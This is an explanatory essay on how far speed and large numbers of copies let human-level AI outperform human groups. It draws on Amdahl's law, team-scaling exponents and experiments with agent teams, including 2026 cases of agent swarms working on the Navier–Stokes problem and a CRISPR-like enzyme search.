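The idea of a mind that is ordinary except for its speed is older than language models. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described it in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He imagined being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually persuade them to open the door. At that ratio, the prisoner has a year to think for every 32 seconds that pass for the captors.

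Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and contrasted it with a stronger kind that would be better as well as faster. He doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. Bostrom's 1998 distinction between weak and strong superintelligence closely follows Vinge's and also uses the example of a dog.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom defined speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His example was a simulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one, which could read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom meant that afternoon to include the years of research as well as the writing. For the typing alone, GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode could produce an 80,000-word thesis in under two and a half minutes.

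A mind that fast would spend much of its time waiting. If a colleague took ten seconds to answer a question, the wait would feel like 28 hours.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for something that can't be hurried. If the thinking goes 100 times faster, it takes 0.9 days. The waiting still takes 10, so the project takes 10.9 days and finishes only about 9.2 times faster.

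In general, let w be the share of the original time that is waiting and k the factor by which thinking speeds up. The project then takes w + (1 − w) / k of its original time, so

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / k)

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / w. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors does not speed up the part of a program that has to run in sequence.

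| Share of waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Cerebras's own tests look like a real case of Amdahl's law. GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 14 times faster in Ultrafast mode, but it finished a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks only 5.6 times faster. If the writing really was 14 times faster, the law implies that about 12% of the original time was spent on other things, perhaps running programs or opening files. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, writing takes up more of the time, and the model finished 6.9 times faster.

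Laboratory science involves much more waiting. If a biologist spends three weeks planning an experiment and analyzing its results, and the cells need three weeks to grow, infinitely fast thinking would only halve the time. Training runs limit AI development in the same way. If a company takes a year to produce a new model and 100 days of that is the final training run, faster researchers can make the whole process at most about 3.7 times faster unless they shorten the run.

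Waiting for human approval can also slow down work done by AI. GPT-5.6 Sol at full speed can write a 10,000-word report in 18 seconds, but a manager needs about 40 minutes to read it before approving it. Companies could remove this delay by letting AI systems act without approval, which is a reason to expect pressure to reduce human oversight as models get faster.

Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same, but a fast thinker would probably change it. A biologist who normally runs five experiments in a row, choosing each one after seeing the last result, could run every plausible version at once if the laboratory had room. A fast thinker could also spend the equivalent of months checking a design before using any equipment, and so need fewer attempts. Both methods reduce w, but they can't reduce it to zero if the answer depends on events in the world.

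OpenAI says that some of its researchers used to run a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and that with Ultrafast they can complete several rounds in a working day. Faster tokens can't shorten a training run, so the model's own work presumably took up most of the night.

### The slow corporation

How much would AI research speed up if the researchers were very fast AIs? Nobody has such a company to observe, so Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question from the other side. Their 2025 post, written mainly by Greenblatt, asks how much a company would lose if its researchers were slower than today's. It compares three imaginary companies:

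| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

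AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 copies of an AI that matches the best human researchers and works 50 times faster. Each copy gets 50 years of working time in one calendar year. The company has 10 million chips, but they seem 50 times slower to the copies, so the table lists 200,000 chips for 50 years.

Greenblatt expects NormalCorp to make progress at least ten times faster than SlowCorp. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he argues that it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be crippled but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra speed stops helping. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than we do could also argue that extra speed would barely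 help their companies, and they would be wrong.

It could still be easier to lose progress than to gain it. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives the example of a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with 100 times less water but gain little from 100 times more. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much for AI, because research has kept benefiting from more computing power even as the field's supply has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012.

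One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* argues that the bottleneck was always the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, not the amount of computing. That number may have stayed about the same, because the experiments grew along with the models. Greenblatt answers that AutomatedCorp could learn from smaller experiments, or aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to that size. But another commenter points out that ideas which work in small models often fail or do harm in large ones, and it is hard to see how anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on systems as weak as GPT-2, from 2019.

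Another commenter objects that SlowCorp is badly off for reasons that don't apply in reverse. Today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips, so SlowCorp doesn't know how to use its 625,000 chips per researcher. It also can't finish a normal training run in a week. A SlowCorp that had always worked this way would have developed other methods and would lose less than Greenblatt's does, though the commenter could not guess how much less. If the SlowCorp gap is partly an effect of sudden change, it isn't good evidence for a gain of the same size at AutomatedCorp.

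Greenblatt tells readers to ignore problems like the length of training runs, or to imagine that SlowCorp's chips are 50 times faster. One reader found this impossible, because SlowCorp would also need faster networks, faster websites and faster deliveries. Greenblatt thinks such outside delays matter little for AI progress over a year.

But the training runs themselves are harder to set aside. To researchers who think 50 times faster, a 100-day run would feel like nearly 14 years. By Amdahl's law, research can speed up 20-fold only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than 5% of the original time, however good or numerous the researchers are. AutomatedCorp might manage that by relying on short runs and doing other work during the long ones. The thought experiment is a good argument against the view that faster researchers would hardly help, but it gives little reason to expect a 20-fold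 speed-up rather than a 5-fold one.

### A better answer, or the same answer sooner

*Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode answered all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes and was about as accurate. Cerebras, which sells the faster hardware, ran the test. If the result is right, whether GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed Claude Fable 5 depends on whether time counts, because their scores are about equal.

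The score s(x, t) in the best-human standard has no time limit. We can add one by writing s(x, t, d) for the best result that x reaches on task t within time d. If a machine is exactly like some person but thinks k times faster, and the task involves no waiting, then

s(machine, t, d) = s(person, t, k × d)

A machine that runs a person's mind k times faster does in a day what the person would do in k days. It gets a better result than the person only if extra time would have improved the person's answer. A fast copy of a good novelist could rewrite each chapter 50 times before the deadline and would probably produce a better book, but speed wouldn't help a copy of someone who can't follow a proof even after years of trying.

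Even without a deadline, speed affects the comparison with a person, because people die. A career lasts about 40 years, and a mind that is 100 times faster fits 4,000 years of work into that time. It can therefore solve a problem that would take one person 500 years, which is longer than anyone lives. Lifespan limits a group less, because its members can train successors.

The DeepMind definition requires a system to finish in about a tenth of the time the expert team would take. By Amdahl's law, no system can meet this limit on a task where more than a tenth of the team's time is unavoidable waiting. If a team has to follow patients for three of its ten years to see whether a drug prevents heart attacks, a system that thought instantly would still need three years, while the definition allows about one. The limit makes sense only if it applies only to time spent thinking, or if such tasks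 don't count as cognitive.

It also makes the verdict depend on how the operator sets up its chips. An operator with 54 chips might meet a strict time limit by running three fast instances but miss it by running 247 slower ones. The second set-up does better on the total-output standard because it produces over 40 times as many tokens.

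## When many copies do better than a few

How much extra copies add depends mostly on the task. A thousand copies of a translator can translate a thousand letters at once, but if a system can't prove a theorem, running a thousand copies of it may just produce a thousand failed proofs. Similarly, an operator that gets 40 times as many tokens from its chips gains nothing if the extra tokens don't help complete the task.

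### How separate efforts combine

In his 1972 book *Group Process and Productivity*, the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted tasks by how a group turns its members' efforts into one result. Three of his types are useful here.

- Results add up: the group's output is the sum of what its members produce, as when clerks process insurance claims.
- The best attempt counts: one success is enough, as when ten people look for a bug in a program and one of them finds it.
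- The weakest link decides: one failure ruins the whole, as when each engineer designs one part of a rocket and any faulty part can destroy it.

Copies help most when their results can be added together. Twice as many copies process twice as many claims, until no claims are left. The total-output standard mostly measures this kind of work.

For weakest-link tasks, extra members can make a group do worse. Suppose a project has 100 parts, a different copy builds each one, and each copy gets its part right 99% of the time. The chance that every part works is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 parts, it is about 0.004%.

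Copies can help here if they repeat each other's work. Suppose three copies build each part and someone can always pick out a version that works. A part then fails only if all three copies get it wrong, which happens one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), and the 100-part project succeeds 99.99% of the time. This makes each part a best-attempt task. But the calculation assumes that the three copies fail independently and that someone can recognize a good part, and either assumption could be false.

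Steiner also argued that groups usually do worse than their members' abilities would allow, because they coordinate badly or their members stop trying. Copies of software probably don't lose motivation when they work in a group, but they still have to coordinate.

### A thousand tries at one problem

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

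1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The tries produce one success on average, but sometimes two or three and often none.

| Chance of success per try | 10 tries | 1,000 tries | 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
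| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying can turn a system that almost never solves a problem into one that almost always does, but it doesn't help a system that never solves the problem.

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system from 2022, solved almost none of its programming-contest problems on the first try, but it solved more than 15% within 1,000 tries and more than 30% within a million. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found the same pattern in many models and several kinds of task. The share of problems solved at least once often kept rising from one try to 10,000. On a set of real software bugs, one open model fixed 15.9% in one try and 56% within 250 tries, while the best system of the time fixed 43% in one try.

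The returns fall quickly, though. In many of those tests, each tenfold increase in tries added roughly the same number of solved problems, so the second thousand tries added far fewer than the first. Schaeffer and colleagues explained why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). On any one problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks as fast as the formula predicts. But a test usually includes some problems where p is very close to zero, and these take so many tries to solve that the total grows more slowly.

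### Recognizing the right answer

All these figures count a problem as solved if any of the attempts is right, but someone still has to find the right one. That is easy with software bugs if there is a good set of automatic tests, which can reject 249 bad fixes in minutes. Brown and colleagues found that without such a check, the usual ways of choosing an answer stopped improving after a few hundred tries.

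Suppose many copies of a model choose an answer by majority vote, and the model gives the right answer once in 1,000 tries and a tempting wrong answer once in ten. After 10,000 tries, the wrong answer leads by about 1,000 votes to 10, and more tries make it more certain to win.

Using a judge to pick out the right answer has a similar problem if the judge is even slightly unreliable. Suppose it approves every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. If p is 0.1%, then 1,000 tries produce about one right answer and ten wrong ones that the judge approves. An approved answer picked at random will be right about one time in eleven.

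Mathematics now has a much better way to tell which attempts succeed. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or an AI can write a proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that writing such proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, and that several of AI's recent mathematical results came with a Lean proof. If AI can both write proofs and translate them into Lean, nobody has to read the thousands of failures. No similar tool can decide which of 1,000 military strategies or business plans is best, so repeated tries should help much less there.

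### Copies make the same mistakes

The formula also requires the tries to be independent. Copies of one model have the same weights, so if one copy misunderstands a problem, the others may well misunderstand it in the same way.

For example, suppose a model succeeds 0.2% of the time on half of a set of problems and never succeeds on the other half, so its average success rate is 0.1%. With 1,000 tries at each problem, it solves about 43% of the set, while the simple formula predicts 63%. With a billion tries it solves 50%, which is the most it can ever solve.

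Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments on how alike copies are in practice. When 30 agents started a programming project at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group of agents were each told to create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. They then ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

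The same similarity can make many copies coordinate badly. In a test where agents shared a computer system with limited capacity, they all decided to request a turn about 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

An operator can make copies less alike by giving them different instructions, documents or parts of the problem. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different histories and won't all be the same model. This variation should help most when the copies fail because they all start the same way, but it can't help if no instructions would lead the model to the answer.

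A thousand copies of one model would probably do worse than a thousand people of the same average ability, at least on tasks where only the best attempt counts. The people have had different teachers and hobbies, so one of them may happen to know what the task requires.

### Returns to more researchers

Research mixes all three of Steiner's types. Economists often skip the details and describe the total with one number, λ (lambda):

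progress per year = speed × (number of researchers)^λ

Charles Jones used this form in a 1995 paper on economic growth. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if λ is 0, one researcher makes as much progress as a million. Economists call the loss when λ is between 0 and 1 "stepping on toes", because researchers duplicate each other's work, wait for each other and compete for the same easy discoveries.

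The exponent doesn't apply to speed, because a faster researcher doesn't get in anyone's way. This matters a great deal for AI. A group of AIs could complete 10,000 times as many steps a day as one researcher with either 10,000 copies at normal speed or 100 copies at 100 times normal speed. The table gives the group's progress in each case as a multiple of one normal researcher's.

| λ | 10,000 copies, normal speed | 100 copies, 100 times the speed |
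|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16 | 398 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 631 | 2,512 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

With a λ of 0.5, the small fast group makes ten times as much progress, provided it doesn't spend its time waiting for experiments, which would limit the benefit of its speed by Amdahl's law.

But operators can't swap copies for speed at that rate. In Erdil's example of 54 chips running DeepSeek-V3, switching from 247 instances to three fast ones divides the number of copies by 82 but less than doubles their speed. The three fast instances would make more progress only if λ were below about 0.14. At 0.5, the 247 slower ones would make about five times as much. On that hardware, many copies make more progress than a few fast ones for nearly any plausible λ, and the case for speed improves only with chips that can raise it without giving up so many copies.

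The philosopher Toby Ord estimated λ for teams of AI agents in *Swarm Scaling*, a short analysis from September 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes his main result, that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to perform equally well. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because they ran in parallel, the team could in theory finish in half the time. Four agents would then match one agent running at double speed, so 4^λ = 2 and λ = 0.5.

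More generally, Ord found that multiplying the number of agents by ten achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. The losses build up as the team grows. If the same rate held for 10,000 agents, which is a big assumption, they would be worth between 81 and 625 times as much as one. Ord had hoped for a lower λ because it would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

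Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the returns could improve as developers learn to make agents coordinate. That seems plausible, since developers have been working on this for perhaps two or three years, while people have had thousands of years to work out how to run large organisations.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, distinguishes doing the same work sooner from solving harder problems. Naam reads the existing experiments as showing that adding agents speeds up work, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Both claims fit the formula for repeated tries. The value of λ describes how much sooner a team would solve a problem that a single agent would eventually solve. But we can't use a λ measured on easier problems to predict whether a team could solve a problem that a single agent never would.

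One of Naam's figures is less convincing as evidence about copies. OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, so a shortage of chips may have limited the number of experiments. The extra tokens may also have gone into choosing better experiments, which wouldn't show up in a count of experiments.

### Experiments with small teams

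The most careful comparison of teams with single agents comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents never talk, and a program joins their answers together at the end.
- Centralized: one agent divides up the work and checks what the others send back.
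- Decentralized: the agents debate as equals.
- Hybrid: one agent is in charge, but the others can also talk among themselves.

This came to 260 combinations, because one model was no longer available for two of the sets. Each team had at most four agents, which shared a total budget of steps equal to the single agent's.

| Tasks | One agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
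| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +81% means that a single agent scored 35% and a team scored 63%. Across all results, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

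The agents' logs explain the two extremes. In the financial tasks, one agent could read news and regulatory reports while another went through a company's official filings and a third looked at its operations. A single agent took the sources one at a time and ran out of steps before it had looked at enough of them. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three moves: look up the recipe, put the stone on the grid and craft it. The team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check materials that all the agents could already see. Only the remaining agent did anything necessary, and the team used up its budget on messages.

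Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to lower scores once a single agent scored above roughly 45%. The results in the table mostly fit this pattern, except on the office tasks. For the software bugs and command-line tasks, each combination was tested on only 20 problems, so one lucky answer raises a score by five percentage points and small differences mean little.

In the same paper, independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2-fold, against 4.4-fold for centralized teams, whose leader could catch mistakes. These figures are estimates of the extra work that poor coordination caused, not of how often the final answer was wrong. Teams gave wrong final answers only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

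The equal budget makes this a fair test of how to organise a fixed amount of computation. But it is stricter than a test of copying needs to be, because a developer that starts 1,000 copies normally runs 1,000 copies' worth of steps. A team that only matches one agent on the same budget may also finish sooner. So the average of −0.3% doesn't show that extra copies are useless. The Minecraft result is harder to dismiss, because the task had almost no parts that could be divided among agents.

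### Larger teams

Fred Brooks, who managed a huge software project at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that more pairs of people may have to talk to each other. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of eight has 28 and a team of 80 has 3,160.

Agents have a similar problem. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Beyond that size, each new agent made the others use more. Teams of about eight were therefore the most efficient, but a developer in a hurry might pay for a less efficient team of 20 if it finished sooner.

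Dependencies between steps also limit how much extra copies can help. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates teams on tasks with many steps, where each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. A coordinator adds a new agent only when a step is ready for it. Suppose such a task has 100 steps that each take one unit of time, and the longest chain of dependent steps is 20. One agent needs 100 units of time, and no number of agents can finish in fewer than 20. Chai scores teams both by the share of steps they finish and by the best result among those steps, which correspond roughly to Steiner's adding-up and best-attempt tasks.

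Searching for security holes in software involves very few steps that depend on earlier ones, and large teams do well at it. Anthropic had 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview search 15 open-source projects, with a shared forum where they could plan and review each other's findings. They found 266 holes using 27 million tokens, while separate agents that searched assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. However, about half of the team's finds were in code that the separate agents were not assigned. In the parts that both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per hole.

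The team did gain something from talking, as its members built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. The two searches had only 12 holes in common, so together they found far more than either did alone. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a team of 45 agents running the weaker Opus 4.8 found only 41 holes.

Agents did much worse when they had to build one product together. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to write a fantasy game in 12 hours. As the teams grew, a smaller share of the agents' contributions made it into the finished game, and that share fell steeply for older models. In teams of 80, agents running two of these older models proposed 876 and 980 changes but finished few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents gave up on them. Agents running most of the newer models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's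 files. Only agents running the newest model, Sonnet 5, both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, regardless of the model or whether the team had a chief executive.

Even a group of four can lose information that one agent would use. In another test, Anthropic gave each agent in a group some facts that everyone had and some that only that agent had. The shared facts pointed to the wrong choice, but the agents' private facts, when combined, pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of four that had to pool their facts were right 17% to 36% of the time with most models, and about 85% of the time with the best one, Mythos 5. Groups of people fail in much the same way, by talking mainly about what everyone already knows.

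That improvement with Mythos 5 suggests that poor coordination is partly a weakness of particular models, which developers can fix. Better organisation helps too. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, uses its smartest models to keep splitting a big job into smaller ones, and cheaper models to carry them out. When it tried rebuilding the database program SQLite this way, different mixes of models gave similar quality at very different costs. If that holds for other jobs, a developer doesn't need every copy to be highly capable. But SQLite already exists, with years of documentation and tests, so planning how to rebuild it is easier than planning something new.

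### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

In September 2026, OpenAI used far more agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for the answer.

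The agents proved that the flow can break down, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In their proof, a smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until it is long and thin. Its center spins faster and faster but also shrinks, so the total energy stays finite while the speed grows without limit.

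An infinite force could easily produce infinite speed, so the difficulty was to keep the force smooth. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms in the equations all become enormous near the end, and the agents had to find a flow in which they cancel so exactly that only a smooth force remains. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so the result means that the equations stop describing the fluid well at that point.

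The official problem comes in four versions. Versions A and B ask for a proof that flows always stay smooth, and C and D ask for an example of a flow that breaks down. OpenAI gave different versions to different groups of agents, and agents could talk only within their own group. OpenAI had started on September 1 with all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. One of the easier problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the version with no outside force in about 50 hours.

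OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched to a better version of the model partway through. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

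Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for one agent working day and night. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to match that. The figure of 880,000 is probably too high, since many of the agents joined partway through. But the effort used about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million per agent, which is 41 tokens a second over the 88 hours. That is close to the normal speed of a large model, so the estimate may not be far off.

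The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, which is about 270 per agent, or one every 20 minutes. For each message, an agent wrote about 48,000 tokens, presumably mostly its own reasoning. The agents therefore seem to have worked mostly separately, with only occasional communication.

OpenAI executives told reporters that they had spent "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. If the computing cost of a fixed job falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate, the Navier–Stokes run would cost about $6,000 five years later.

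Nobody ran the experiment with fewer than 10,000 agents, so we don't know whether it needed that many. Ord estimates that a tenfold cut in agents makes the work three to five times slower. At that rate, 100 agents would have taken 9 to 25 times as long, or one to three months instead of four days, which is a small difference for a problem that had been open for 90 years. The quality of the model was probably much more important than the number of agents. OpenAI began the effort because its new internal model had done so much better on tests than earlier ones, and it seems unlikely that 10,000 copies of a 2023 model would ever have found the proof.

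The case also met the conditions under which copies help most. One success was enough, Lean could confirm it, and OpenAI deliberately made the groups different from each other. Few problems outside mathematics and programming are so well suited to using many copies.

### Who deserves the credit

The dispute over the proof bears on the question of how much of the success came from the agents. OpenAI started work after hearing a rumor that others had solved two Millennium problems. It later realized that the rumor was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had been working privately for most of a year with help from Claude and Codex, building on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In August they showed that solutions to the Euler equations can break down under a smooth outside force.

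Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the forced approach after hearing of this unpublished work. Almost nobody else he knew of was trying it, and he had put all his drafts into Codex. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data. He also complains that OpenAI at first played down how much its staff had guided the agents.

OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before it was public. It credits Buckmaster and Alpöge with the forced Euler result and points out that its own Euler proof covers the unforced version. It first said it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

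Nobody seriously disputes the mathematics, and Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in it. But even a rumor is useful to someone with 10,000 agents, because it suggests that p is above zero, which more tries can't establish until one succeeds. OpenAI might never have spent millions of dollars on a problem it thought was out of reach.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). This is a stronger result than a proof that relies on an outside force. They too relied heavily on AI, and they had the advantage of coming 11 weeks later. Still, two mathematicians who knew the subject well went further than a swarm of 10,000 agents had, which suggests that good direction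 can help as much as adding a great many copies.

### A search for something like CRISPR

Anthropic announced a result in biology in September 2026, the same month as OpenAI's proof. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or 2.3 years for one agent, which is roughly a fortieth of the Navier–Stokes effort.

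A database search is much easier to divide among agents than a proof, because each agent can search a different part of the data and one that finds nothing doesn't delay the others. But a computer can't confirm what an unknown enzyme system does the way Lean confirms a proof, so someone has to make the enzymes and test them in a laboratory. As of early October, their function was still unknown. Another 950 agents might have found more candidates, but the laboratory would also have had more to test.

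The discovery also led to an argument about credit. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, people had already told the 950 agents roughly where to look, so the agents had less to search than the size of the databases suggests.

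## Whether enough human-level copies amount to a superintelligence

An AI that only matches human experts might still count as a superintelligence if its owner ran enough copies. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system does every cognitive task as well as a human expert.
2. Its owner can copy it and speed it up at will.
3. The copies' work combines at least as well as people's work does.
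4. Therefore, with enough hardware, the system outperforms any group of humans.

The conclusion is that the system meets the best-group standard, although no single copy has to be smarter than a person.

The argument has a gap even if all three premises are true. An expert isn't usually the best person in the world at a task, and "any group of humans" includes groups that contain the best person. Copies of a good physicist should match a team of equally good physicists, but they might not match a team that includes Einstein, because the premises don't establish that more copies can make up for less talent.

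Premise 1 will probably never be exactly true, because AI ability is uneven. By the time a system is as good as an expert at its worst task, it will probably be far better than any expert at many others, which helps the argument. But people often make the same argument about AGI, and Genewein and colleagues use that term for a system at the level of a median person. On tasks where such a system is only average, the argument holds only if copying can turn average work into expert work.

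Premise 2 looks fairly safe in the long run, though "at will" is an exaggeration, since chips and electricity are limited and an instance can only run so fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, by multiplying the growth in computing per dollar (1.5), spending (2.5) and the efficiency of algorithms (3). If that continued for a decade, effective computing power would grow 10 billion times, and for each instance people can run today, they could run more instances than there are humans.

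### Forty-six thousand copies

The DeepMind definition requires a superintelligence to beat tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years, and to do it in about a tenth of the time. Suppose there are 20,000 experts and each works 2,000 hours a year. Their total is

20,000 × 10 × 2,000 = 400 million hours

A copy that never stops works 8,760 hours a year, so about 46,000 copies at human speed could supply all those hours in one year. The training hardware in the earlier example could run about 208,000 copies at roughly that speed, more than four times as many as needed. If each copy worked ten times as fast as a person, about 4,600 would be enough.

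So the copies can supply enough hours. But this calculation treats an hour from the 46,000th copy as equal to an hour from the first, even though copies can duplicate work and wait for each other. The 20,000 people on the human team do this too, so the comparison depends on whether the copies lose more time this way than the people do.

The exponent λ gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In a year, a copy that never stops works 4.38 times as long as a person. For n copies to make as much progress in one year as the team makes in ten, we need

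4.38 × n^(λ of copies) = 10 × 20,000^(λ of people)

| λ of people | λ of copies | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 46,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 65,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 104,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 3,800 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 5.5 million |

The answer changes little if people and copies work together equally well, but it changes more than a thousandfold if one side is somewhat better at it. Even 5.5 million copies is well below the 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents that Li and Bye think the world's recent chips could run, though those chips have many owners. Applying a λ measured on small teams to millions of copies is also a large extrapolation, and the table doesn't cover problems that need a better mind.

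### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book describes speed superintelligence, collective superintelligence (many smaller minds working together) and quality superintelligence. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, summarise the last as a mind at least as fast as a human one but much more intelligent in kind. *Superintelligence 5* compares the three forms to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

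A fast enough mind can mostly replace a large group, because it can do every part of a project itself, one after another, without having to coordinate with others. The main exception is that members of a group have different knowledge and approaches, although one fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

More workers can't always make up for a lack of speed, because some steps have to wait for others. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* points out that no number of people working together will ever write an operating system in one minute. The same article describes corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence that lack the other two forms.

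Whether speed or numbers can replace quality is much less clear. Bostrom distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building something else. He thinks all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. A million copies of an ordinary AI researcher might design a brilliant AI, which could then solve a problem they couldn't solve themselves.

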